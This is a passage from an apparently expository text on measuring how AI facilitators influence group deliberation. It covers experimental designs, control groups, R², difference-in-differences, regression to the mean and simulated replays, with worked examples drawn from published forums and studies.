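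An AI's label can also change its effect. In their second experiment, Vuk and colleagues introduced the same bot to different groups as "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)", "Alex (AI Participant)" or "Alex (AI Moderator)". Adding "AI" made no significant difference to the number of arguments people used. But when the label did not mention AI, calling the bot a moderator had a clearly larger effect than presenting it as an ordinary participant, by 0.24 standard deviations. The moderator's messages also appeared in orange. An estimate of an AI's effect therefore reflects its title and appearance as well as its messages.

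When the AI is a participant, organisers must also decide whether a person takes its place in the comparison group. If the AI joined four people, a comparison with four people measures the effect of adding an AI, while a comparison with five measures the effect of replacing a person with one. The choice matters because even a member who goes along with the others can affect the result. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that AI agents with no mediating role could change which shared conventions a group settled on, through many small adaptations that each made sense locally. When the AI is a drafter, the comparison group exchanges opinions without any mediation. The experiments with the Habermas Machine included this comparison.

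### When AI-free groups use chatbots

A group without an official AI may still contain people who ask a chatbot what to say. Møller and colleagues gave members in one condition of their experiment a private AI chat window, and 94.4% used it at least once. About a quarter of their 960 messages were requests to check facts. Only 13–16% of the comments they posted shared text with the AI's answers, so a search for copied wording would have missed most of the influence.

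In the control groups, which had no AI tools, participants believed that 13.8% of the others were using AI. This figure measures suspicion rather than actual use, and people are often wrong about who wrote what. In one transcript from the charity experiment, a participant posted a long, polished paragraph in favour of a 40/30/30 split, followed by "Guy how about this", and the group adopted the split. It is impossible to tell from the transcript whether the paragraph came from a chatbot or from someone who writes formally when making a case.

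A few private users can affect many groups. If 10% of the people in AI-free groups consult a chatbot, 41% of groups of five (1 − 0.9⁵) contain at least one of them. Suppose that in the running example a single private user moves a group five points, as far as the official AI facilitator would. Average support in the AI-free groups then rises from 57% to about 59%, and the measured effect falls from five points to three. The city would need nearly three times as many groups to detect the smaller difference as reliably.

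The error can also go the other way. If the private chatbots argued against closing the street, support in the AI-free groups would fall to about 55%, and the facilitator's effect would appear to be seven points. The problem is hardest to notice when the facilitator and the private chatbots run on the same model. Any slant they share would then affect both arms, and the subtraction would remove much of the effect the auditor is trying to measure.

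Discarding the groups where somebody used a chatbot could bias the comparison, because people who look for help may be less informed or more invested in the question than the others, and the remaining groups would no longer be the ones the draw produced. The usual solution is to compare all the groups as the draw assigned them and report separately how much private use took place. If the organisers know that 41% of AI-free groups were affected, they can divide the measured three points by 0.59 to recover the original five, but only if they assume that private use had the same effect as the facilitator.

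Where possible, it is better to prevent participants from using outside chatbots. Alsobay and colleagues disabled copying from the briefing papers, partly to stop people from pasting them into a language model. This slows cheating, but participants can still use their phones. Supervised in-person meetings give organisers more control, and asking participants confidentially afterwards whether they used a chatbot can provide at least a lower-bound estimate of how many did.

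Whether private chatbot use counts as contamination depends on what the city wants to compare the facilitator with. If it wants to know how residents would deliberate with no AI at all, any private use distorts the comparison. If it wants to know what would happen if it didn't provide the facilitator, some residents would consult chatbots on their phones anyway. Groups in which residents are free to do this are then the right comparison, provided that residents in the groups with the facilitator are equally free to do so.

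## Comparing groups led by different facilitators

Organisers who will not let any group meet without a facilitator can still measure how much facilitators matter by assigning them to groups at random. If the outcomes of one facilitator's groups differ from those of another's by more than chance would explain, the facilitators are responsible. When facilitators express their own opinions, researchers learn how much the outcome varies with who leads. If researchers choose the opinion each facilitator expresses, they also learn whether groups move towards it.

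### The national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe

An early test with human leaders took place at a national forum in the African island state of São Tomé and Príncipe. The United Nations Development Programme ran the forum, in which citizens met in groups around the country to discuss its economic priorities. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied the results in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*. The forum drew its discussion leaders at random from a pool of civil society leaders and public officials. Because some of them led several meetings, the researchers could separate a leader's influence from the effect of who attended.

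On many of the questions, the identity of the leader accounted for more than a third of the variation in what meetings concluded. This share of variance explained, written R², compares two kinds of spread:

R² = variance of the leaders' averages / variance of all the meetings' results.

It is 0 when every leader's meetings have the same average outcome, and 1 when leaders differ but each leader's meetings all have the same outcome.

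Humphreys and colleagues use a simple model to interpret the figure. A group left to itself chooses option 1 with probability q, and a share α of the leaders favour option 1. A leader who dislikes the group's choice manages to reverse it with probability β, which measures the leaders' power. Groups whose leader favours option 1 therefore choose it with probability q + (1 − q)β, and the other groups with probability q(1 − β). The gap between these probabilities is exactly β. If p is the overall share of groups that choose option 1, then

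R² = α(1 − α)β² / [p(1 − p)], where p = (1 − β)q + βα.

Suppose groups and leaders are both evenly split, so that q and α are 1/2. R² then equals β², and an R² of one third means that leaders can reverse about 58% of the choices they dislike. They would reverse only 29% of all choices, because half the time they already agree with the group. If 90% of leaders favour option 1 while groups remain evenly split, the same R² means that leaders can reverse about 76% of the choices they dislike. R² is therefore not the share of decisions that leaders changed. In this model it never exceeds β, so Humphreys and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on the leaders' power.

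The bound applies to the true R², and chance inflates the R² of a limited sample. If 40 leaders with no influence each ran three meetings, their averages would still differ by chance, and R² would be about (40 − 1)/(120 − 1), or 33%. A raw R² of one third therefore means little without a test that accounts for the number of leaders. Humphreys and colleagues ran an F test that did this and also accounted for differences between locations. It rejected the hypothesis of no leader effect in nine of twelve cases at the 0.10 threshold and in seven at 0.05. Chance alone would typically produce about one rejection at 0.10 and fewer than one at 0.05. Leaders almost certainly had some effect, but its size is less certain.

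The assigned leader sometimes missed meetings. For those meetings, the researchers made a second version of the data that replaced the actual leader with one drawn from those who should have attended. A trial with AI will need a similar rule for when a model fails and a backup takes over, because a model may fail more often in long or heated discussions.

Random assignment also does not show which feature of a leader had the effect. When the researchers averaged each leader's meetings, gender remained a strong predictor on two issues and age on another two. Meetings also tended to reach conclusions that matched the leader's own preferences. But Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, note that the researchers recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, by which time a leader could have adopted the group's view. Spada and Vreeland consider this unlikely, because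 it would require leaders who were both very influential and very easily influenced.

Participants' private opinions changed much less than one might infer from the R². In surveys before and after the forum, Humphreys and colleagues found no significant overall change except on tax, where the average preferred rate fell from 16% to 11% and the median stayed at 10%. Leaders may have moved their groups in opposite directions, or changed people's minds only briefly. Leaders also reported their meetings' conclusions, so some of their influence may have come from what they wrote down. The researchers suggest that future experiments separate moderating from reporting. To do this for an AI that both chairs a meeting and writes it up, an experimenter could assign the two jobs independently, so that some groups have an AI chair and a human note-taker and others the reverse.

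### Moderators with assigned opinions

Spada and Vreeland avoided the uncertainty about leaders' own views by assigning the views at random. In 2007, the 107 students on a politics course at Yale University voted on their coursework. They chose first between writing three short papers and writing one short and one long paper, and then between two exam formats. The majority's choice was binding, and the students did not know they were in an experiment. Before each vote, they talked for 15 minutes in one of 24 groups, most with four or five members. Twelve graduate students moderated the groups.

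For each discussion, the draw gave every group either a neutral moderator or one with a script favouring one option. Slanted moderators made three short statements, at the beginning, halfway through and at the end, and could otherwise only nod or shake their heads. In one script, the moderator argued that finding ideas is the hardest part of writing and that a long paper needs fewer of them. This influence was mild compared with what one of the researchers saw in 2009 in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where moderators of participatory budgeting interrupted, shouted and even threatened participants.

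The results for the writing requirement were:

| Moderator's script | Preferred the long paper before | Voted for the long paper after |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of three short papers | 4 of 34 (12%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Neutral | 8 of 41 (20%) | 7 of 41 (17%) |
| In favour of the long paper | 4 of 32 (13%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |

The vote for short papers was 14 percentage points higher in groups whose moderators argued for them than in groups with neutral moderators, and the vote for the long paper was 20.5 points higher in groups whose moderators argued for it. About half of the 14-point difference existed before any moderator spoke, because fewer students in the groups with moderators favoring short papers had wanted the long paper. After adjusting for earlier preferences, the researchers estimated the effect of arguing for short papers at 7 points, which they could not distinguish from chance.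 The same adjustment raised the estimated effect of arguing for the long paper to 23 points.

The published 95% confidence interval for the 20.5-point estimate runs from 0.07 to 41 points and treats the students as independent. Spada and Vreeland argue that this is legitimate because they formed the groups at random. Random formation makes groups alike before they talk, but each group had a single script, and its members then influenced one another. Even slight similarity within groups would widen the interval enough to include zero.

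Comparing the two opposite slants gives firmer evidence. Support for the long paper was 35 points higher when the moderator argued for it than when the moderator argued against it. Assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the interval for that difference is roughly 11 to 58 points. This comparison also holds the amount of talking roughly constant. The neutral moderators said nothing at the halfway point, so comparing them with slanted moderators mixes the effect of an opinion with the effect of an extra interruption.

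In the exam discussion, 94% of students with a neutral moderator voted for the more popular format, compared with 74% of those whose moderator opposed it and 97% of those whose moderator supported it. The difference between 94% and 97% could easily be due to chance, and support had little room to rise. An AI that reinforces what most people already think may similarly change the vote very little, even if it makes it harder for the minority to argue its case.

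*Participatory Decision Making* (Spada and Vreeland, 2010), an earlier version of the study, reports how many students changed their answers across both discussions. None of the 58 whose moderator supported their existing preference did so, compared with 15 of 90 with a neutral moderator and 25 of 66 whose moderator argued for something else. Few of those 58 students were likely to switch anyway, because 53 of them already held the majority view, and people in the majority seldom switched under any moderator. A fairer comparison includes only students who initially preferred three short papers. With a neutral moderator, 1 of 31 of them switched to the long paper, and with a moderator who argued for it, 5 of 25 did.

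The experiment does not separate the effect of the moderator's argument from the effect of the moderator's endorsement. Students may have found the reasons convincing or followed the person in charge. This difference matters in practice for an AI because a developer can forbid endorsements much more easily than it can remove every one-sided argument.

A procedural rule had an effect of similar size. The researchers randomly assigned some groups to let everyone speak once before anyone spoke twice. In the writing discussion, support for the less popular long paper was 17 points higher under this rule, regardless of the moderator's script. The rule had no such effect in the exam discussion, so the finding needs replication. Still, an audit that checks only for biased statements would miss this kind of influence.

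### Random assignment with AI facilitators

A human moderator can lead only a few groups and leads each one a little differently. One AI model can lead hundreds of groups under identical instructions, though its messages will still vary with what people write. Experimenters can therefore measure each AI facilitator's average result far more precisely than Humphreys and colleagues could measure a human leader's.

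*Randomising the model* shows how much the choice of supplier matters. In the smaller charity study, for example, Parisi and colleagues gave three models the same instructions. With so few facilitators, R² depends heavily on which models are in the trial, so it is better to report each model's average with its confidence interval.

*Randomising the instructions* keeps the model fixed and varies what it is told to do. A city could tell the AI to summarise in a randomly chosen half of the groups and to ask questions in the other half. The difference in outcomes between the two halves measures the effect of the instruction.

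*Randomising a deliberate slant* follows Spada and Vreeland's design. In a trial about the shopping street, the AI would argue for closure in some groups and against it in others. This measures how far someone could use an AI to push residents, and also tests the audit. If the auditor can't detect slant in a model told to argue for closure, finding none in the ordinary model is not reassuring. But the trial doesn't show how slanted the ordinary model is. It also exposes people to one-sided argument, which is hard to justify before a binding vote. Spada and Vreeland balanced the opposing scripts and avoided misleading arguments, and the majorities were so large that the experiment did not change either result.

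*Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, reports a Dutch experiment on climate policy. The researchers were concerned with group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to leave a discussion with more extreme versions of the views they brought to it. They used the language model DeepSeek-V4 in two roles. In one, it looked for common ground, summarised the remaining disagreement and suggested a compromise. In the other, it introduced missing perspectives. The researchers had sorted the answers of more than 12,000 people to a Dutch climate survey into typical profiles, and the AI picked one that nobody in the chat seemed to represent and raised the objections of someone with that profile. It drew on the same collection of evidence in both roles.

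Sixteen master's students took part in four groups of four. Each group discussed compulsory home energy improvements with one version of the AI and more wind farms in the North Sea with the other. Every discussion had five rounds. In each round, the students chatted for two and a half minutes, and then the chat froze for 30 seconds while the AI posted its message.

Most groups led by the AI that introduced missing perspectives moved away from their initial leaning. Two of the four groups led by the AI that sought common ground moved further in the direction they already leaned, most clearly a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. The students also rated the first AI higher for broadening the range of arguments, with an average of 5.17 against 3.98.

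The difference is plausible, since a summary of a one-sided discussion is likely to be one-sided too, but four groups are too few to establish it. Even if all four had become more extreme with one AI than with the other, a result that uniform would occur by chance one time in eight. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive and note that the groups' starting positions differed between the two conditions. This matters because a group that starts near the end of a scale has more room to move toward the middle than to become more extreme.

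The experiment had no AI-free groups either. Like-minded groups often become more extreme on their own, so the AI that sought common ground may have made its groups more extreme or may merely have failed to prevent the shift. The design can only show how the two roles differ.

Xia and colleagues measured each group's movement relative to its own starting point. This suits an AI like ArgumentBot, which tends to push against the majority in each group. These pushes could cancel out across an evenly divided population, but in a panel where most groups begin in favour of wind farms, they would add up to a shift against the farms.

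### When one model leads every group

A comparison between facilitators can only reveal how the facilitators differ. Suppose two AI facilitators each lead two groups of residents discussing the street closure. Without an AI, support would have been 52% in one of each facilitator's groups and 62% in the other, and the panel's average would have been 57%, below the 60% needed to pass. A facilitator's slant is the number of percentage points it adds to support in every group it leads.

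| Slants | First facilitator's groups | Second facilitator's groups | Panel average | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 52%, 62% | 52%, 62% | 57% | 0 |
| +5 and +5 | 57%, 67% | 57%, 67% | 62% | 0 |
| 0 and +10 | 52%, 62% | 62%, 72% | 62% | 0.5 |
| −5 and +5 | 47%, 57% | 57%, 67% | 57% | 0.5 |

When both facilitators add five points, the proposal passes because of them, yet R² is zero, as it would be if neither had a slant. Adding the same amount to every result moves the average but doesn't change the variance. R² is also zero when a single model leads all four groups, for the same reason. When the slants are −5 and +5, the facilitators account for half of the variation, even though the panel's average is the same as it would have been without the slants. R² therefore measures how much it matters which facilitator a group gets, not how far the facilitators moved the overall result.

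The model of Humphreys and colleagues has the same limit. If all leaders favour option 1, α is 1, and the numerator α(1 − α)β² is zero however powerful the leaders are. The researchers draw a parallel with electoral systems, where a difference between countries with majority voting and those with proportional representation would prove that institutions matter, but finding no difference would not prove that they don't.

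Comparing groups led by different facilitators can miss a shift that the facilitators have in common. In the charity experiment, the Global Fund for Women received less under both AI facilitators than without one. If Parisi and colleagues had compared only the two facilitators with each other, they would have found a gap of 1.7 percentage points and missed the larger shift common to both. Similarly, if DeepSeek-V4 tends to favour wind farms whatever its role, comparing its two roles in the Dutch experiment will not reveal that.

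Using one model for every group also removes a protection that a panel of human facilitators provides. Spada and Vreeland recommend choosing and assigning moderators at random, partly because their biases may then offset one another. If 25 moderators have independent slants with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, and each leads the same number of groups, the panel's average slant has a standard deviation of 10/√25, or 2 points. If a single moderator leads all the groups, it stays at 10. A model that leads every group is like that single moderator, because no other facilitator's slant can offset its own.

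Adding models from other developers helps only if their slants differ. Models trained on similar text may lean the same way, and comparing their groups won't reveal a slant they share. Using human facilitators in some groups would give the auditor a comparison outside that shared training, though people have slants too. To measure the AI's full effect relative to having no facilitator, the auditor also needs some groups that meet without one.

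## Following opinions before, during and after the discussion

When one AI model leads every group, there may be no comparison group, but the organisers can still poll members before and after the discussion. The two polls show how far each person's opinion moved and in which direction. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses the opinion shifts in deliberative polls as a benchmark for the influence of language models. The polls don't show why opinions moved, and some would have moved without any deliberation.

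### Why answers change between two polls

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report on a 2023 deliberative poll that the technology company Meta ran with Stanford. Over one weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should treat their users. A control group of 1,108 people only answered the two surveys. On some proposals, the control group's average moved as much as the participants' did, or more. The table shows changes on a 0–10 scale of support, rounded to two decimal places:

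| Proposal | Participants | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: chatbots may use emotional cues if the user knows | +0.48 | +0.49 | −0.01 |
| Spain: informed users may use chatbots as they like, including for romance | +0.30 | +0.38 | −0.08 |
| Germany: people may use chatbots in their relationships without telling the other person | −0.11 | −0.57 | +0.45 |

In Brazil, support rose by half a point among participants, but it rose by the same amount among people who had no discussion. Polling only the participants before and after would have made the forum look like the cause. In Germany, participants' opinions hardly changed while the control group turned against the proposal, so the same kind of poll would have missed the forum's effect.

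Survey researchers use the term *panel conditioning* for changes in people's answers that come from having answered the questions before. A first survey may prompt people to think about a topic or notice it in the news. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Panel conditioning in difficult attitudinal questions* found that novice respondents answered "don't know" more often than trained ones, but found no systematic effect on the preferences people expressed. A control group is useful either way, because its answers also reflect any news that affected everyone.

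Extreme answers also tend to drift towards the average, which is called *regression to the mean*. Francis Galton described it in the nineteenth century, when he noticed that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than themselves. A survey answer partly reflects a passing mood or a misread question, so somebody who gives an unusually low answer will probably give a higher one next time. If the average μ and the spread stay the same, and r is the correlation between people's two answers, then

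expected second answer = μ + r × (first answer − μ).

If μ is 5 and r is 0.4, people who first answer 1 will average 3.4 the second time. An auditor who found that the strongest opponents of the street closure had softened by 2.4 points would therefore have no evidence that the AI persuaded them. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that this drift is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme when there is no equivalent comparison group.

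Polling people twice before the discussion reduces the problem. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests repeated baseline measurements for trials of pain treatments, where patients may enrol during a flare-up. In the example above, averaging two opening polls raises the 0.4 in the formula to 0.57, so people whose two answers average 1 would drift to 2.7 instead of 3.4. However, this requires an extra survey, which might itself change people's answers.

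Finally, participants do other things between the polls that may change their views. The share of Brazilian participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 62.0% before the Meta forum to 74.3% after it, and some may have changed their views because they tried a chatbot at home. Participants also read briefing papers, heard experts and listened to one another.

An extra survey partway through can separate some of these influences. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session of deliberation. Changes that appeared by the middle survey cannot be due to the three-day session.

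Simulated participants like those in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) can't stand in for an AI-free control group. The study used 498 language-model agents, each based on a real respondent's record, to try to reproduce the Shin-Kori panel. The agents matched neither the panel's opening opinions nor its later changes. With one model, support for resuming construction fell from 63.3% after the study materials to 45.0% after three rounds of debate, but it also fell to 47.6% when the agents produced sealed monologues instead of debating.

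### Subtracting the control group's change

The usual correction is called *difference-in-differences*:

AI's effect = (after − before, with the AI) − (after − before, without the AI).

In the running example, the difference-in-differences is the 12 − 7 = 5 points calculated earlier. It differs from a comparison of final levels only when the groups start at different levels. If the groups with the AI had gone from 53% to 65%, the final levels would differ by 8 points, but the difference-in-differences would still be 5.

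The method relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that both sets of groups would have changed by the same average amount without the AI. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) writes it as

E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰).

Here E means the average, Y⁰ is the opinion a person would hold without the AI, the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the times of the two polls, and A records whether the person's group got the AI. The method also assumes that the AI had no influence before the opening poll. An announcement that an AI will chair the meeting could violate this assumption if it changes people's first answers.

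Regression to the mean can violate the parallel-trends assumption. Suppose the three-point head start in the example arose by chance. If r is 0.4, only about 1.2 points of it would remain at the second poll without any AI, so the best estimate of the AI's effect is 8 − 1.2 = 6.8 points rather than 8 − 3 = 5. In a randomised experiment, a regression that adjusts for opening opinions makes this correction.

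Adjusting for the opening poll in a regression gives a more precise estimate than subtracting it. If individual answers have variance σ² in each poll and correlation r between polls, changes have variance 2(1 − r)σ², which is larger than σ² whenever r is below 0.5. Subtracting the opening poll then gives a noisier estimate than ignoring it. With r at 0.4, the variance is 1.2σ² for changes and 0.84σ² after adjustment. Difference-in-differences, which compares changes between groups, is more useful when organisers could not randomise and the groups have lasting differences, for example because they come from different districts.

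The Meta forum shows why it matters whether participants and the control group start with similar opinions. The largest effect in Germany was a rise of 1.01 points, relative to the control group, in support for chatbots taking their information mainly from national organisations. But the German participants had started 0.70 points below the control group on this question, so part of the rise may be regression to the mean. The largest effect in Brazil is more convincing. Support for letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user fell by 1.15 points relative to the control group. Participants had started 0.67 points below the control group, so regression to the mean would have made this fall smaller.

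Such gaps can appear even though the organisers divided interested people between the deliberation and control groups before the event. Only 38.9% of those invited to deliberate were in the participant sample, while 73.8% of the control group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those willing to complete a second survey, and may respond differently to new information. YouGov, the polling firm, weighted the samples by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this doesn't remove differences in motivation.

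*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a better comparison, which Arnesen and colleagues used. Two groups deliberated on different topics, so each could serve as the control for the other. To isolate an AI's effect, organisers can instead wait until people arrive before assigning groups at random.

Chang and colleagues found significant differences in 30 of 144 comparisons (36 questions in each of four countries), where chance alone would produce about seven. The forum therefore probably changed some opinions, but these figures cover the whole event.

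### Four measures of change

Because opposite shifts cancel out in an average, Goyal and colleagues use three measures alongside the change in the mean:

- *Change in variance* is the percentage by which the spread of opinions grows or shrinks. A fall is convergence.
- *Stance softening* is the correlation between people's first answers and their later changes, with the sign reversed. It is positive when low answers tend to rise and high answers tend to fall, relative to the average change.
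- *Kendall's τ* compares every pair of people. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both polls minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

Suppose five residents rate the street closure from 0 to 10, and their average rises by one point in each of three scenarios:

| | Before | Everyone moves equally | Opinions converge | Ranks reshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
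| Ana | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Carla | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| David | 7 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Eva | 9 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Variance | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Stance softening | – | undefined | 1 | 0.74 |
| Kendall's τ | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When everyone moves up by one point, all ten pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. Softening is undefined because everyone's rating changes by the same amount. When the ranks reshuffle, the final ratings are the same five numbers as in the first scenario, so the mean and variance are also the same. But five of the ten pairs have changed order, so τ is (5 − 5)/10 = 0.

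Each measure could reveal a different kind of AI influence. A facilitator that favours the closure would raise the mean. One that keeps proposing compromises might reduce the variance and increase softening while leaving τ near 1. A facilitator that convinces some sceptics and raises doubts among some supporters would lower τ, perhaps with no change in the mean. All four measures need a control group, because people's answers vary between polls even when nobody tries to influence them.

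### Two forums with survey-only controls

Goyal and colleagues applied these measures to the 2023 Meta forum and to a larger one in 2022, in which 6,342 participants from 32 countries discussed bullying and safety in virtual worlds. Another 6,101 people served as controls. The figures below are medians across 71 questions in 2022 and 44 in 2023, except for the two rows of percentages marked with an asterisk:

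| | Participants 2022 | Controls 2022 | Participants 2023 | Controls 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that changed order* | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose* | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Stance softening | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

The control groups converged on nearly every question without any discussion. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to panel conditioning. Regression to the mean alone doesn't explain it, because if both polls contain equal amounts of noise, some people move in from the extremes while others move out, and the spread stays the same. In 2022, disagreement fell further among people who only answered the poll twice than among those who joined the discussions. An organiser who had only the participants' answers might have credited the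 discussions with reducing disagreement.

Reshuffling was greater among participants on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, but the difference was small. The share of pairs that changed order, (1 − τ)/2, was only about three percentage points higher. The same people answered all the questions in each forum, so the results on 69 out of 71 questions, though in the same direction, are not independent confirmations. The researchers' significance tests treat the questions as independent observations, which probably makes the p-values too small.

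Goyal and colleagues suggest that the reshuffling reflects genuine reconsideration, but less careful answers in the second poll would have a similar effect. If the spread of answers is the same in both polls, stance softening equals √((1 − r)/2), so it rises as the correlation r falls. Even random answers, with r at 0, would give a softening of about 0.71. A weaker correlation between the two polls usually lowers τ as well, so the lower τ and the slightly higher softening may have a single cause. A third poll some weeks later could help identify that cause, because reconsidered opinions should last better than careless answers.

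All these measures leave out people who answered "no opinion" in either poll. In 2022, the share without an opinion fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants and from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls. A facilitator could considerably influence people who are forming their first opinion, so an audit should report separately which side these people joined.

These controls cannot isolate the effect of the automated moderator, because it ran in every room. Gelauff and colleagues describe how, besides keeping time, it privately prompts quiet participants to speak and can suggest to them the arguments their group has discussed least. Organisers vet these arguments in advance, but which ones the moderator suggests could still affect opinions.

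A trial in Finland comes closer to testing the moderator's effect. It randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform with only the automated one. Gelauff and colleagues, who include developers of the platform, report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. This is some evidence that replacing the human moderator made no large difference. It does not show how either kind of moderator affects opinions compared with having none, and shifts described as "similar" could still differ by five points, the size of the effect in the running example.

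### What people said and how opinions moved

Transcripts can show what people heard between the two polls. Goyal and colleagues analysed 116 group discussions from *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 event at which 617 people from American colleges discussed political, climate and economic reforms. Language models rated 6,232 statements for novelty, justification by examples or anecdotes, and support for the proposal (from 0 for opposition to 2 for support). They then compared these ratings with each group's average change in opinion, adjusting for the group's opening opinion and the topic.

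A room where statements were one point more supportive shifted about 1.6 points further towards the proposal on the 0–10 scale. The link was stronger when people justified their statements well, but the novelty of the statements made no detectable difference. The ratings contain some error, since all four human raters agreed on only 15 of 40 sample statements. The model's ratings tracked the human consensus about as closely as a typical rater's did.

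Goyal and colleagues call the analysis observational because nobody controlled what people said. Participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing papers and then spoken in favour of the proposal, in which case their statements reflected the shift rather than caused it. The event also had no control group.

The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for people who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of the room. Their opinions also followed the discussion, by about 1.2 points. This makes the briefing papers a less likely explanation. Participants were randomly assigned to rooms, so a silent member's private reaction to the papers should not match the reactions of those who spoke. But people may also stay silent because someone else is already saying what the silent person has come to think.

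The same problem would be worse for an AI facilitator that reads the discussion before it writes. If residents start to favour the street closure, an accurate summary will sound more favourable too. The summary's tone would then predict the final poll result even if no resident had read it.

### Polling around individual messages

More frequent polls narrow down when opinions changed. In an experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, people's answers moved by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale during seven minutes with a chatbot. The average was 0.24 points among people who watched an unrelated video instead, so more than half as much movement can occur without an AI.

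The chatbot group's answers then moved another 0.55 points during the group discussion. The two stages add up to 0.97 points, but the average distance between first and final answers was 0.73, so some people must have moved one way and then back. An auditor therefore can't find an AI's effect on the outcome by adding up the jumps after individual messages.

Researchers can also record opinions during a discussion. In *DEBATE* (2025), a dataset of human conversations, participants gave a private opinion at the start and end and wrote a short public post before each of three paired chats. An audit needs private opinions throughout, because people may adjust a public post to suit the person they are about to chat with.

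Suppose the residents privately rate the closure every two minutes, and average support rises from 54 to 58 out of 100 just after the AI posts a summary. The timing suggests that the summary raised support, but the rise could have other causes. A resident may have made a strong argument just before the AI summarised it. Support may already have been rising by two points between polls, leaving only the other two points to explain. And a facilitator instructed to step in when a discussion goes badly will post at unusually bad moments, from which the discussion might have recovered anyway. Fixed posting times, like ArgumentBot's, avoid the last problem, but each message then always arrives at the same stage of the conversation.

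Randomising the timing deals with all of these explanations. Just as Parisi and colleagues randomised the order of their conditions, organisers could randomise single messages. At each opportunity, the AI would draft a message, and the software would then randomly decide whether to post it. The effect of posting is

average change after posted messages − average change after withheld messages.

If support rises by an average of 4 points after posted messages and 2.5 after withheld ones, posting adds 1.5 points in the short run. The AI has to write each message before the draw, because comparing posted messages with moments when it had nothing to say would bring back the original problem. Organisers who don't want to withhold anything could randomly delay messages by a few minutes and check whether opinions move later too.

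The 1.5 points measure the effect of one more message in a discussion that already has an AI. If the AI had framed the whole question in its opening remarks, that influence would be present whether later messages were posted or withheld, so only a comparison with AI-free groups could reveal it. Six random decisions within one group also provide less information than six separate groups.

Frequent polls can disturb the discussion because they interrupt people, and because someone who has just recorded a rating may want to stay consistent with it. A poll that appears only after the AI posts also draws attention to the message, so polls should appear on the same schedule whether or not the software posts the draft. Organisers can reduce the burden by polling each resident at only two or three randomly chosen times, but they will then need more groups for the same precision.

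## Replaying the discussion with altered AI messages

Randomly withholding an AI's messages shows how much they matter on average, but not whether a particular group would have voted differently after a fairer summary. To investigate this, researchers can replay the recorded discussion from the moment of the summary, with the summary removed or changed. The real residents can't take part again as if they had never read it, so language-model agents usually play them.

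### The procedure

1. *Choose the message* by a rule fixed in advance, such as the AI's first summary in every group. An auditor who picks the messages that look most slanted will overstate the AI's usual influence.
2. *Write the alternative.* Delete the message, or replace it with a neutral or opposite version.
3. *Build the simulated participants.* Give each agent one resident's profile and opening poll answers, and the discussion up to the chosen message. Withhold everything later, including the final poll, so that the agents can't copy the real outcome.
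4. *Regenerate the later turns.* The agents continue the discussion. The AI facilitator also writes new messages, using the same model and instructions as in the real meeting, because it would have reacted to a different conversation.
5. *Poll the agents* with the question from the final poll.
6. *Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times*, both with the altered message and with the original.
7. *Subtract* one average from the other:

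effect of the message = average result with the original − average result with the alternative.

The change made to the AI's message determines which effect the replay measures. Suppose the AI's summary listed three arguments for closing the street and one against. Deleting the summary measures its whole effect, including the pause it created and the reminder of what people had said. Replacing it with a summary that lists two arguments on each side isolates the effect of the imbalance. Replacing it with one that lists one argument for and three against measures the difference between two opposite slants, which is about twice the effect of the imbalance if both slants are equally strong.

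The auditor replays the discussion with the original message as well as the altered ones, even though the city already knows how the real meeting ended. Agents don't behave exactly like residents, so comparing the altered replays with the real result would mix the effect of the message with the errors of the simulation. If the altered replays are compared with a replay of the unaltered record, the same agents produce both results.

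The auditor needs to replay each version repeatedly because language models' output is partly random. If the standard deviation of final support across replays is 5 points, then with R replays of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/R). That is 2.2 points with 10 replays of each version and 0.5 points with 200.

Running more replays does not remove an error that all of them share. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, with and without a language model for members to consult. A neutral model had more influence in like-minded groups than in mixed ones. Chance is unlikely to explain this result across so many runs, but every simulated person was a language model, so the runs could all share the same error. The researchers rightly present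 their findings as hypotheses for future studies.

### Asking new people to read the record

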